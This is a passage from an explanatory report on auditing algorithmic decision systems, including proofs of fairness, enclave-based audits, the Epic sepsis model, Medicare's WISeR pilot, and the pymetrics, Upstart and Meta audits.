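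*ZK-SR117* (2026) instead proves the gap on actual records. It divided 32,768 US mortgage applications from 2022 into 32 batches and proved each in under 4 seconds. The combined figure was within 0.29 percentage points of the true gap. The bank commits to the data, and a random value selects the records so that the bank cannot pick favourable ones. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains why such precautions matter. Several earlier systems allow the company to supply the test data itself, and a valid proof about forged data is not evidence about real applicants.

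Researchers have also proved that a model is robust, for instance that a typo in a patient's reported symptoms would not change the predicted risk. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) did this for networks with up to 2.9 million weights. A proof took five minutes to produce and ten seconds to check.

### Hardware that reports which program ran

Some processors contain a secure enclave, an area whose memory even the owner of the machine cannot read. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it with a key that nobody can extract. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the fingerprint with that of the published program.

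*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses secure enclaves for both the audit and the advice. The developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave and the auditor loads encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed statement linking the result to fingerprints of the weights, test code and test data. Later, a user sends a question to an enclave that first checks that it has the audited weights. The reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, question, answer and audit result.

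Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits each. It ran at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on a general-purpose processor without an enclave and $5.80 inside the enclave. Switching from the GPU to the general-purpose processor therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and adding the enclave slightly more than doubled it. They expect a version on GPUs with secure modes to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use, or about 60 cents per 100,000 tokens.

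Hardware is therefore not always cheaper than proof. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, or about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens, for a model four times as large. That is well below what the enclave prototype cost, although the comparison favors Sable because the figure counts the tokens in the question as well as the answer and leaves out the cost of running the model.

The prototype also lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. An auditor should be wary of this, because the two models may differ in how often they recommend drug A. They differed on a general knowledge test, where the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%, though part of that gap came from other differences in the set-up.

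Everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Song adds that the method ties a provider to particular chips and does not work on some of the specialised chips that large AI companies use. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on a manufacturer it trusts. But a single insecure chip could then leak the model or the auditor's tests.

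## Checking the advice where it is used

A sepsis alert or a prescribing tool can do well in its developer's tests and still give poor advice at a hospital with different patients, records and habits. The deployer is in the best position to find this out, because it has the local cases and can see what its staff did with each recommendation. A hospital could go about it in six steps:

1. Ask the developer what the system predicts, which patients supplied the data, how accurate it was for each group, and who paid for its development.
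2. Run the system silently on local patients for a few months, hiding the output from staff so that it can't change what happens, and compare the output with the outcomes.
3. Choose the threshold from these local results and from the number of alerts staff have time for.
4. After launch, record every recommendation, what the doctor did with it and what happened to the patient.
5. Set alarm levels in advance, and name someone with the authority to switch the system off.
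6. Repeat the silent run after each update.

### Why a developer's figures may not hold locally

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Let *s* be the system's sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom it flags. Let *t* be its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone, and let *p* be the share of all patients who have the condition. Then the share of alerts that are correct is

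$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-t)(1-p)}$$

Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, 47% of its alerts are correct. At a hospital where 2% have it, only 14% of alerts are correct, so nurses have to check about seven patients to find one who has the condition. The system's sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, but staff at the second are more likely to start ignoring its alerts.

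Sensitivity and specificity can also change from place to place. A model may have learned that an order for a particular blood test is a sign of sepsis, because doctors at the original hospitals ordered it only when they were worried. If nurses at another hospital order the test for everyone on admission, the order is not a sign of sepsis there. The developer and the hospital may also define the condition differently, or use different cutoffs for what counts as an early prediction.

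To measure a sensitivity of around 33% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital testing the system on its own patients needs about 340 who have the condition. If 7% of hospital stays involve the condition, that means roughly 4,900 stays, so a small hospital may have to pool its results with others.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known local test of this kind concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early antibiotics matter. Epic, a large US vendor of health-record software, supplied a model that scored each patient's risk every few minutes. Epic had fitted the model to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and told customers its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used it before any large independent evaluation appeared.

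Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the results per 1,000 stays come to about the following:

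| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all stays. Even if it had alerted staff only once per patient, they would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had usually noticed the illness without the model. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, about one in every 38 patients with an alert.

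Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's seems to come from timing. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, inside Epic's range. By then doctors have often started ordering tests and drugs, and the model can pick up their suspicion from the record. Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That objection is reasonable for the alert threshold, but changing the threshold does not change the AUC.

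Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined the timing problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using about 77,000 stays at the same health system. The AUC was 0.62 when they used predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, when they used only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

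A weak predictor may still be useful if the right people get the alert. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of the Epic model with 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department. When doctors and pharmacists saw the alert, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours when it was hidden. Patients in the alert group also spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial took place in one department with pharmacists ready to respond, so the benefit may not carry over to a ward where nobody is assigned to respond.

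Epic revised the model in 2022. It changed the definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The studies by Wong, Kamran and Tarabichi all used data from before the revision, so their figures don't show how well the current version performs. But local training gives each hospital its own learned function, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence about the next, and the silent run becomes more important.

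### What US rules gave hospitals

For a short time, US rules helped hospitals know what to test for. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software, and its 2024 HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. These included who developed and funded the tool, which patients the training data covered, whether race or other personal characteristics were inputs, which uses the developer warned against, how the tool had been tested outside its original setting, and how often the developer would update it. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the tools' risks, such as those to safety, fairness and privacy, and publish a summary.

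The rule set no minimum accuracy. A developer had to complete the attributes only for tools it supplied itself, and could mark some of them as unavailable. Even so, a hospital could have learned from such a list how Epic defined sepsis, which would have been more informative than an AUC. The funding entry covered the kind of fact that Practice Fusion kept from its doctors.

ONC's HTI-5 rule of October 2026 removes the 31 attributes and the risk-management duty. It cuts 14 certification criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026, 60 days after publication, and some parts take effect on 1 January 2027.

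ONC gives its general reasons in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). It wants to reduce the burden on developers so that they have more time for what individual hospitals need. It expects lower barriers to attract more competitors and so give hospitals more choice. It also wants to rebuild the voluntary certification programme around standard ways for programs to exchange health data.

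California was among those who objected to the change. The case for keeping the attributes is strongest for hospitals with little bargaining power. A large university hospital can put the same 31 questions into its contract and refuse to buy without answers, but a small rural hospital may have to take what the vendor offers. More competition helps hospitals only if they can tell the products apart. ONC has a point that a completed form can't replace a local test, since a developer can fill it in accurately and the tool can still be poor. But that is a better reason to improve the form than to drop it, because the form told hospitals what to test.

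Hospitals have duties of their own under a 2024 federal nondiscrimination rule, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The rule covers health organisations that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital, and bars them from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. They must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. This requirement applies to both written rules and learned functions, and has been in force since May 2025.

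The duty to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs, so it can miss proxies. The cost-predicting software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex but not race, so a hospital would have had to examine it only for age and sex. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital could not find the racial skew by checking a list of inputs. The government said that when judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it might consider what the developer had told the hospital about the risk of discrimination. Once HTI-5 takes effect, developers will have less reason to tell hospitals anything, and a hospital that never asked could more easily say it did not know.

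### Overrides and alarm levels

After launch, the most useful records a hospital can collect are of overrides, cases in which the doctor rejects the recommendation. Each record should include the recommendation and score, the system's version, whether the doctor opened the alert, what the doctor did instead and why, and the later outcome. A short menu of reasons with an "other" box will probably get more answers than a blank field.

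If doctors override only 5% of recommendations, the advice may be excellent, or doctors may be accepting it without thinking. To find out, the hospital can ask independent clinicians to review a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendations. Suppose the review finds that 20 of 200 recommendations were wrong, and doctors had overridden only 3 of those 20. The low override rate would then reflect inattention more than good advice.

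Alarm levels should allow for chance. Say doctors normally override 12% of recommendations, and the system makes 400 a week. The standard error of the weekly rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{400}} \approx 0.016$$

An alarm set three standard errors from the usual rate would go off below about 7% or above about 17%. The lower limit matters because a sudden fall may mean doctors have stopped checking. If nothing changes, the alarm will go off by chance about once every 370 weeks. A hospital that watches 20 separate measures every week should expect a false alarm roughly every four or five months.

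Small groups are harder to monitor. If only 40 of the 400 weekly recommendations concern patients from one ethnic group, the limits for that group lie about 15 percentage points above and below the usual rate, so a serious change could go unnoticed. The hospital can combine several months of data for such groups, but it would then notice problems later.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Its traditional form has seldom required doctors to get permission before a procedure. Since January 2026 it has tested such a requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Private companies, one for each state, use AI to help review requests. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS),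 is in effect the deployer.

WISeR covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections into the spine. The government has some reason for concern. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* cites a government inspector's warning that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13, had risen nearly 700% in two years. Doctors who do not want to request approval first can treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment.

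The companies are paid in an unusual way. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, they receive a percentage of the savings attributed to their work, which the Government Accountability Office described as a share of "averted expenses". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 to obtain records about the programme. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) puts the companies' share at up to 20%.

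As safeguards, CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, withholds a company's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and reduces the company's pay for low quality scores. EFF reports, from records CMS released, that this reduction is only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company wrongly denies 100 requests of equal value, patients win 10 appeals, and the company takes the full 10% cut. It still earns 81% of what it would have earned with no appeals and no penalty. The safeguards therefore depend heavily on how many patients appeal.

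### What CMS wrote to its vendors

CMS did monitor the companies. Hanson describes letters from January to March 2026, published that October through EFF's lawsuit, in which the agency confronted four of the six:

| Vendor and state | What CMS raised | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three | Took full responsibility and wrote that it had fixed most causes |
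| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and denied any effect on clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | A portal that missed its opening date and then an extended deadline | None in the release |

Most of these complaints concern delay and paperwork. Only the letter to Virtix raises the possibility that the decisions were skewed. EFF reports that Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the programme's first three months, and that two companies together denied over 20,000. As Hanson points out, the letters do not show that anyone lost medically necessary care.

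Approval rates from these months are also hard to compare between states. According to EFF, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A high approval rate in Ohio during that time would not show how well the software judges requests.

### Sixty-two per cent, then 84

The most quoted figures come from Texas, where Cohere Health does the reviews. EFF's complaint reports that 62% of requests were "initially approved" and 84% were approved after human review, and cites these figures as a sign that the AI denies too much care. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* instead describes 62% as the share approved "on the first submission". Both sources rely on reporting by the Washington Post's WP Intelligence service.

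The records CMS later released do not appear to show which description is right. The figures were in the press by March 2026, before EFF had received any records. EFF's September account of about 1,000 released pages gives denial counts for two vendors but no approval rate for Texas. Cohere was not among the four companies that got the CMS letters. The two percentages should therefore be treated as reported but unconfirmed by the documents.

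If they are correct, out of every 100 requests 62 were approved at first, 22 more after clinical review, and 16 not at all. If reviewers changed only the initial non-approvals, they reversed

$$\frac{84 - 62}{100 - 62} = \frac{22}{38} \approx 58\%$$

of them. If reviewers also turned some approvals into denials, they must have reversed more than 58% of the non-approvals to end up at 84%. For example, if they withdrew 5% of the approvals, the figure would be 66%. CMS requires clinical review only for denials, so 58% is probably close.

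"Reversed" may be the wrong word, though. A Cohere spokesperson told Medscape Medical News (2026) that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", and that clinicians review the more complex cases. On that account, the software passed the 38 requests to clinicians without deciding them, and the clinicians approved 22.

CMS likewise says that appropriately licensed clinicians determine all recommendations for non-payment, using standardised and evidence-based procedures, in a policy quoted by The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). PYMNTS reports that Abe Sutton, director of the CMS Innovation Center, expected approval rates to differ from those of private Medicare plans, particularly at first. Cohere's chief medical officer expected approval rates to rise as doctors learned what documents to send.

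Those private plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. EFF's complaint also makes this comparison, but it is weak because the 92% covers the whole country and many kinds of care, while WISeR covers 13 services that the government picked because it suspected overuse. One would expect a lower approval rate under WISeR if that suspicion were right, but also if the reviews were too strict.

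### Payment, caution or error

The Texas percentages fit several explanations:

| Explanation | How it would produce the gap | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company makes automatic approval hard to get, hoping that some doctors give up | Many abandoned requests, and more referrals for expensive procedures with equally good records |
| Caution | The software approves only clear cases and leaves the rest to clinicians | A written policy to that effect, and quick approvals without new documents |
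| Error | The software misreads the records | Independent reviewers find that the first submission already met the criteria |
| Missing documents | Doctors leave something out and send it later | Most later approvals follow a new document |

Critics who favor the payment explanation tend to overlook that a company earns its share only when a request does not lead to a paid claim. If the 22 patients approved after review went on to have their procedures, Cohere earned nothing by delaying them. A financial motive would show more clearly in the 16 final non-approvals or in requests that doctors dropped while waiting, and the gap between 62% and 84% includes neither.

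There is some evidence of errors in other states. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that a reviewer denied a request because of numbness, even though he had documented four times that the patient had none. An Arizona doctor received a denial about the middle of the back for a patient who needed a neck injection. Doctors suspect that AI made these mistakes, but a tired human reviewer could also have made them. The head of Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, has said he knows of no AI hallucinations there.

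People close to the programme disagree about how much the software matters. An engineer quoted by Think Global Health claims that CMS employees make the final decisions, which would leave the vendors' technology with little or no role. But the Government Accountability Office concluded that the notice launching WISeR effectively transferred authority to decide certain claims to the vendors. An auditor would have to establish who makes the decisions before asking whether the software influences them.

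In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress asked CMS for figures that would narrow the possible explanations: the share of non-approvals that doctors appeal, the share of those appeals that succeed, and the percentage of refused requests that end in a paid claim (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). If most appeals succeeded, error or undue strictness would become more likely. If few doctors appealed, the success rate would be less informative, because those who appeal probably have the strongest cases.

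Later approval rates will also need careful interpretation, because the mix of doctors submitting requests may change. CMS planned to exempt doctors from July if at least 90% of their requests were approved. Suppose 300 of 1,000 requests come from such doctors, who have a 95% approval rate, and the overall rate is 84%. Once they stop submitting requests, the overall rate falls to 79%, even though neither the software nor the reviewers have changed.

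### How human review can hide a skew

Clinical review protects patients, but it makes the software harder to audit from final decisions. Suppose that 100 patients from group X and 100 from group Y request a procedure in a programme with the Texas approval rates, and that 84 in each group meet the criteria. The software is tilted against Y, and the clinicians correct it completely:

| | Group X | Group Y |
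|---|---|---|
| Approved at once by the software | 70 | 54 |
| Sent to a clinician | 30 | 46 |
| Approved by the clinician | 14 | 30 |
| Approved in the end | 84 | 84 |

The final approval rates are identical, so an auditor who saw only those would find no skew. Yet patients from Y are about one and a half times as likely to have to wait for a clinician, which is a real harm in a programme where some decisions took weeks. The equal rates also depend on the clinicians. If they became overworked and approved only a third of the cases that reached them, the final figures would be 80 for X and about 69 for Y, even if the software stayed the same.

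Clinicians can also add to a skew by following the advice too readily. Doctors at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied corrected only a little of the software's skew. EFF cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions. In October 2026 it also questioned whether WISeR's reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the software. If they do not, a clinician's signature on a denial is not evidence that the clinician properly checked the software's advice.

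To separate the software's effect from the clinicians', the deployer has to save the software's first output before anyone reviews it. It can then hide that output from the clinician in a random sample of cases. Suppose clinicians approve 70% of requests when they cannot see the output and 58% when they can. Because the cases were selected at random, the software is probably lowering approvals by about 12 percentage points. Detecting that difference takes roughly 250 cases in each group, which is few for a programme where two vendors issued 20,000 denials in three months.

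## Dividing the audit among developer, deployer and overseer

To explain why the prescribing software favours drug A, an auditor needs evidence from several organisations. The developer knows what it trained the software to predict. The clinics know which patients got the drug and how they fared. A regulator may have complaints from forty other clinics. All of them have reasons to withhold some of this evidence.

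| Evidence | Who holds it | Why they might withhold it | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target label and rejected models | Developer | They may show that it knew of a fairer option | Former staff, dated commitments |
| Training data | Developer and its suppliers | Privacy, licences, fear of rivals | The clinics that supplied the records |
| Sponsorship contracts | Developer and sponsor | Fines or prosecution | The sponsor's payment records |
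| Thresholds and local settings | Deployer, sometimes the developer | They show who chose the cut-off | Logged scores and recommendations |
| Overrides and outcomes | Deployer | Patients may sue, and privacy rules apply | Insurance claims, disease registries |
| Test cases | Overseer | The developer could tune the system to them | Nowhere until the test is over |
| Complaints from many sites | Overseer | They may show that it acted too late | Patient groups, journalists |

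The developer holds most of the evidence about what causes a skew in the system's advice, and has the strongest reasons to withhold it. Usually only the developer has the staff, data and equipment to retrain the system, so an audit without its help will rarely do more than measure the skew. But if the developer runs the audit alone, outsiders have little reason to believe the result. In a joint audit, the developer does the work only it can do, while someone else controls the test cases and the report.

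### A procedure for three parties

For the prescribing software, a joint audit could run as follows:

1. The three parties write down the claims and the pass marks. One claim might be that, at every clinic, the software recommends drug A to at most 2 in 100 more patients than the guideline supports.
2. The developer fixes the version by publishing a commitment, and gives the overseer access to a working copy. The overseer replays some of the clinics' logged cases to check that patients get that version.
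3. The overseer chooses the test cases and does not show them to the developer beforehand.
4. If the tests find a skew, the developer runs experiments to find the cause while the overseer watches.
5. The clinics send outcomes and overrides straight to the overseer, so the developer cannot filter them.
6. The overseer publishes the findings, and any party that disagrees adds its reasons.

The parties have to agree on the pass marks before they see the results, because afterwards each will know which threshold suits it. Developers can also treat a pass mark as a target. Raghavan and Kim (2026) examined tests that compare selection rates between groups, including the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8 for impact ratios. They argue that such tests have limits even for judging past decisions, and that using them as an objective while building a model creates further problems, including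 opportunities for gaming.

A model that falls short of a fixed pass mark can still pass by chance. If the mark is an impact ratio of 0.8, a model with a true ratio of 0.75 has about an 11% chance of passing when the measurement has a standard error of 0.04. A developer that tries 20 such models, with independent errors, has an 89% chance that at least one will pass. The overseer should therefore apply the pass mark to cases the developer has never used.

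Watching the developer's experiments proves little unless the overseer also controls some of the details. If the suspicion is that heavily marketed clinics taught the function to favour drug A, the overseer can decide which clinics' records to remove and set the random numbers that start each training run. The developer commits to each result as it appears. The overseer then picks a few runs and has an independent engineer repeat them. If the developer invented 3 of 10 results and the engineer repeats 3 runs chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one invention is

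$$1 - \frac{7 \times 6 \times 5}{10 \times 9 \times 8} \approx 71\%$$

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) makes developers and users jointly responsible for auditing and safety monitoring in hospitals, with each reporting problems to the other. The auditor starts from the clinical task and lists the ways the system could fail and what each failure would do to a patient. The auditor then works out which parts of the system could cause each failure and tests for it. The paper suggests looking for patterns in the system's mistakes, comparing groups of patients, and submitting deliberately difficult cases.

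Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited software that finds hip fractures in X-rays in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system for the detection of proximal femoral fractures*. They reported an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, but also found that the software made more errors in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. At another hospital, the chosen threshold produced a considerably different balance between missed fractures and false alarms. The developers could not have discovered this shift without that hospital's X-rays.

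Feedback between a hospital and its supplier is a good way to find and repair faults, but the two may share an interest in keeping quiet about them, since patients could sue both. Patients therefore also need an overseer who can publish what the hospital and supplier would prefer to settle in private.

### The scope of the pymetrics audit

When Northeastern University audited the hiring software of pymetrics in 2020, the company knew about the audit and helped with it. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, call this a cooperative audit. The university and the company signed a contract in March 2020 that set the general scope of the audit. Within that scope, the auditors investigated five questions:

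- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups?
- Do the models use sex or race as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying doctored data?
- Could pymetrics' own staff release a biased model, by mistake or on purpose?
- Does the way pymetrics cleans its data undermine the test?

Pymetrics paid in full, through a grant to the university, before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. They did not tell the company beforehand which specific questions they would investigate or which tests they planned. The lead auditor published the contract, work plan and budget, along with his promise not to take a job with a competitor, on a page called *Algorithm Audits*. The audit team alone wrote the original report, *Auditing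 the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, but removed the section on model training from the public version at the company's request.

The auditors got manuals, source code and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One notebook was a blank template. The other seven came from completed client projects, but only one of them included its data. The auditors worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided, and they watched an employee train a model and put it into use to confirm that the company worked this way. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith, for example in relying on pymetrics to draw the random sample of five notebooks.

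The auditors found that the code calculated the ratios correctly and that no model used sex or race as an input. They also fed the process doctored data of the sort a dishonest client might produce, for instance by having one employee play the games 50 times under different names. Every time, the process either produced a model that passed or stopped before release.

The weakest point was that a data scientist could skip the fairness test and upload a model, because no software prevented it. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

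The auditors' most detailed test concerned missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. This could distort the results if groups played differently, and 19 of the 64 measurements differed significantly between men and women. The auditors tried several other ways of filling the gaps, but the fairness results hardly changed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits of the audit.

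Those limits left important matters unexamined. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex, such as Black women, and they did not judge whether the games predicted success at work. They also did not audit the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants. The code they examined tested each model on a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each demographic group. They warned that these players might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, but took some reassurance from the yearly checks.

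Bommasani and colleagues later found, among real applicants, adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 positions. Both this result and the 2020 audit's can be correct. The audit showed that pymetrics carried out its pre-release test as described, which is useful to know, but an employer told only that the software had "passed" could easily have taken it to mean more. A better first claim would have been about the selection rates of actual applicants for each position.

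### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Upstart, an American lending platform, uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, and its inputs include borrowers' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended a historically Black or Hispanic-serving college. Upstart disputed this. The group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, then negotiated an audit with the company instead of going to court.

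The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) made the law firm Relman Colfax the independent monitor. Upstart would pay up to 1.75 million dollars, whatever the monitor concluded. The monitor chose the tests after hearing from both sides and had the final say on its reports. Upstart could not dismiss the monitor without good cause. If the monitor left, the agreement would last a day longer for every day without a replacement.

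In return, the campaigners promised not to sue Upstart over lending discrimination during the agreement, and not to disparage a letter in which the federal regulator had given Upstart's approach some protection from enforcement. The monitor also could not publish how Upstart had scored on any particular test, so outsiders know that the monitor found a gap but not how large it was. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations. If it refused one and did not change its mind within 30 days, the campaigners could sue.

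Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) found no quantitative evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. The monitor warned that its method did not cover combinations of inputs formed inside the model, which might act as proxies even if no single input did. It also found that Upstart approved Black applicants at a lower rate, by a margin that was statistically significant and large enough to matter. Differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female borrowers were too small to meet the monitor's standard for further review.

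The monitor then searched for a less discriminatory model and found one that it thought would probably have met Upstart's needs. Relman Colfax notes that Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished the analysis. The monitor could no longer recommend replacing Upstart's model with the alternative, so it recommended that Upstart run the same search on its current and future models. An agreement that fixed the version, or required Upstart to rerun the comparison before each update, would have avoided this problem.

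Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, but it and the monitor never agreed on how accurate an alternative model has to be. The monitor argued that any measurement of accuracy is uncertain, so an alternative should count as good enough if it is likely to perform within the current model's range of uncertainty. Upstart replied that this would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. The monitor was not persuaded, but accepted that a court might require an alternative to match the current model's measured accuracy exactly.

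A simplified example shows what they were arguing about. Suppose a lender's model classifies 90% of *n* = 10,000 test loans correctly. With *a* for accuracy, the 95% range is

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = 90\% \pm 0.6\%$$

An alternative halves the gap in approvals between Black and White applicants and is correct on 89.6% of the loans. It would probably qualify under the monitor's approach. If it had to match the original's accuracy exactly, it would fail because it gets 40 more loans wrong out of 10,000.

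The monitor has the better argument against exact equality, because even if two models are equally good, the alternative will measure slightly worse about half the time by chance. Relman Colfax warned that under such a rule lenders "may rarely if ever" adopt fairer models. But Upstart's worry is also partly justified. With only 1,000 test loans, the range widens to about 1.9 points either way, so a lender that tested less would have to accept less accurate models. A lender that gave up 0.4 points at each of five updates would lose 2 points. The parties could have dealt with both problems by comparing models on the same large set of loans and agreeing on a minimum accuracy for every update.

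Late in the process, Upstart offered its own less discriminatory model, which it said could substantially reduce the gap in approvals. The monitor did not validate that claim. The final report still shows the public what the parties disagreed about and why, and a later court or regulator could settle the dispute. If the parties had published only what they agreed on, readers would have seen a list of improvements and missed the most important question.

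### A settlement that set targets for Meta

In June 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit in which the US Department of Justice accused it of discriminating in how it showed housing adverts. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a system that would bring the audience for each housing advert closer to the audience the advertiser had chosen. The settlement calls the difference between these audiences a variance. If women make up 50% of the people eligible to see an advert but receive 62% of its views, the variance is 12 percentage points.

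Meta and the government agreed on numerical targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the variance for sex at or below 10 points in 91.7% of the housing adverts covered, and that for estimated race or ethnicity at or below 10 points in 81.0%. Guidehouse, an outside consulting firm, checked Meta's compliance, and a federal court supervised the agreement, which was due to run until June 2026. This arrangement was much stricter than the audits of pymetrics and Upstart because the targets were public and Meta could not withdraw at will.

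Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the result from outside Meta in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) by buying adverts, as any advertiser can. Meta's system did reduce the variance, but advertisers reached fewer people for the same money.

They also found two weaknesses in the targets. The settlement counts views instead of people, so showing an advert to the same woman five times counts as much as showing it to five women. Meta could also meet a target by reducing one group's access without improving another's. For example, if an advert with an evenly divided audience gets 700 views from men and 300 from women, cutting the men's views to 300 removes the variance without showing the advert to any more women.

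Guidehouse could therefore accurately confirm that Meta had met its targets while people looking for homes gained little. Before the parties sign, they should identify the easiest way to pass and add a measure that would expose it. For Meta, this could have been the number of different people in each group who saw a housing advert per thousand dollars spent. A later test by researchers outside the agreement is also worthwhile, because they are free to ask whether the target was a good one.

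### Auditors whom the company pays or invites

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its rival KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers compared how the auditors checked three duties, which concern users' control over recommendations, adverts aimed at minors, and adverts based on sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation.

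The ban on showing minors adverts based on profiling applies when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18. YouTube's auditors wrote that the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure and did not explain how they had checked. Meta's auditors treated the age a user had entered as reasonable certainty. Both platforms passed. The Facebook and Instagram reports were almost identical in method and conclusions, though the platforms have different users.

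The audits also differed on the duty to give users control over recommendations. YouTube's auditors changed the settings, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that the settings worked, without measuring how large the effect was. TikTok's auditors wrote that they could not get enough evidence to tell whether the settings had worked properly throughout the audit period, and they gave a negative conclusion.

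Solarova and colleagues observe that auditors who admitted limits reached negative conclusions, while those who made unsupported claims reached positive conclusions. If that is typical, platforms have an incentive to prefer less thorough auditors. But the pattern comes from four reports by two firms. KPMG may have been stricter than EY, or TikTok's evidence may have been worse. The researchers also saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may contain the missing figures.

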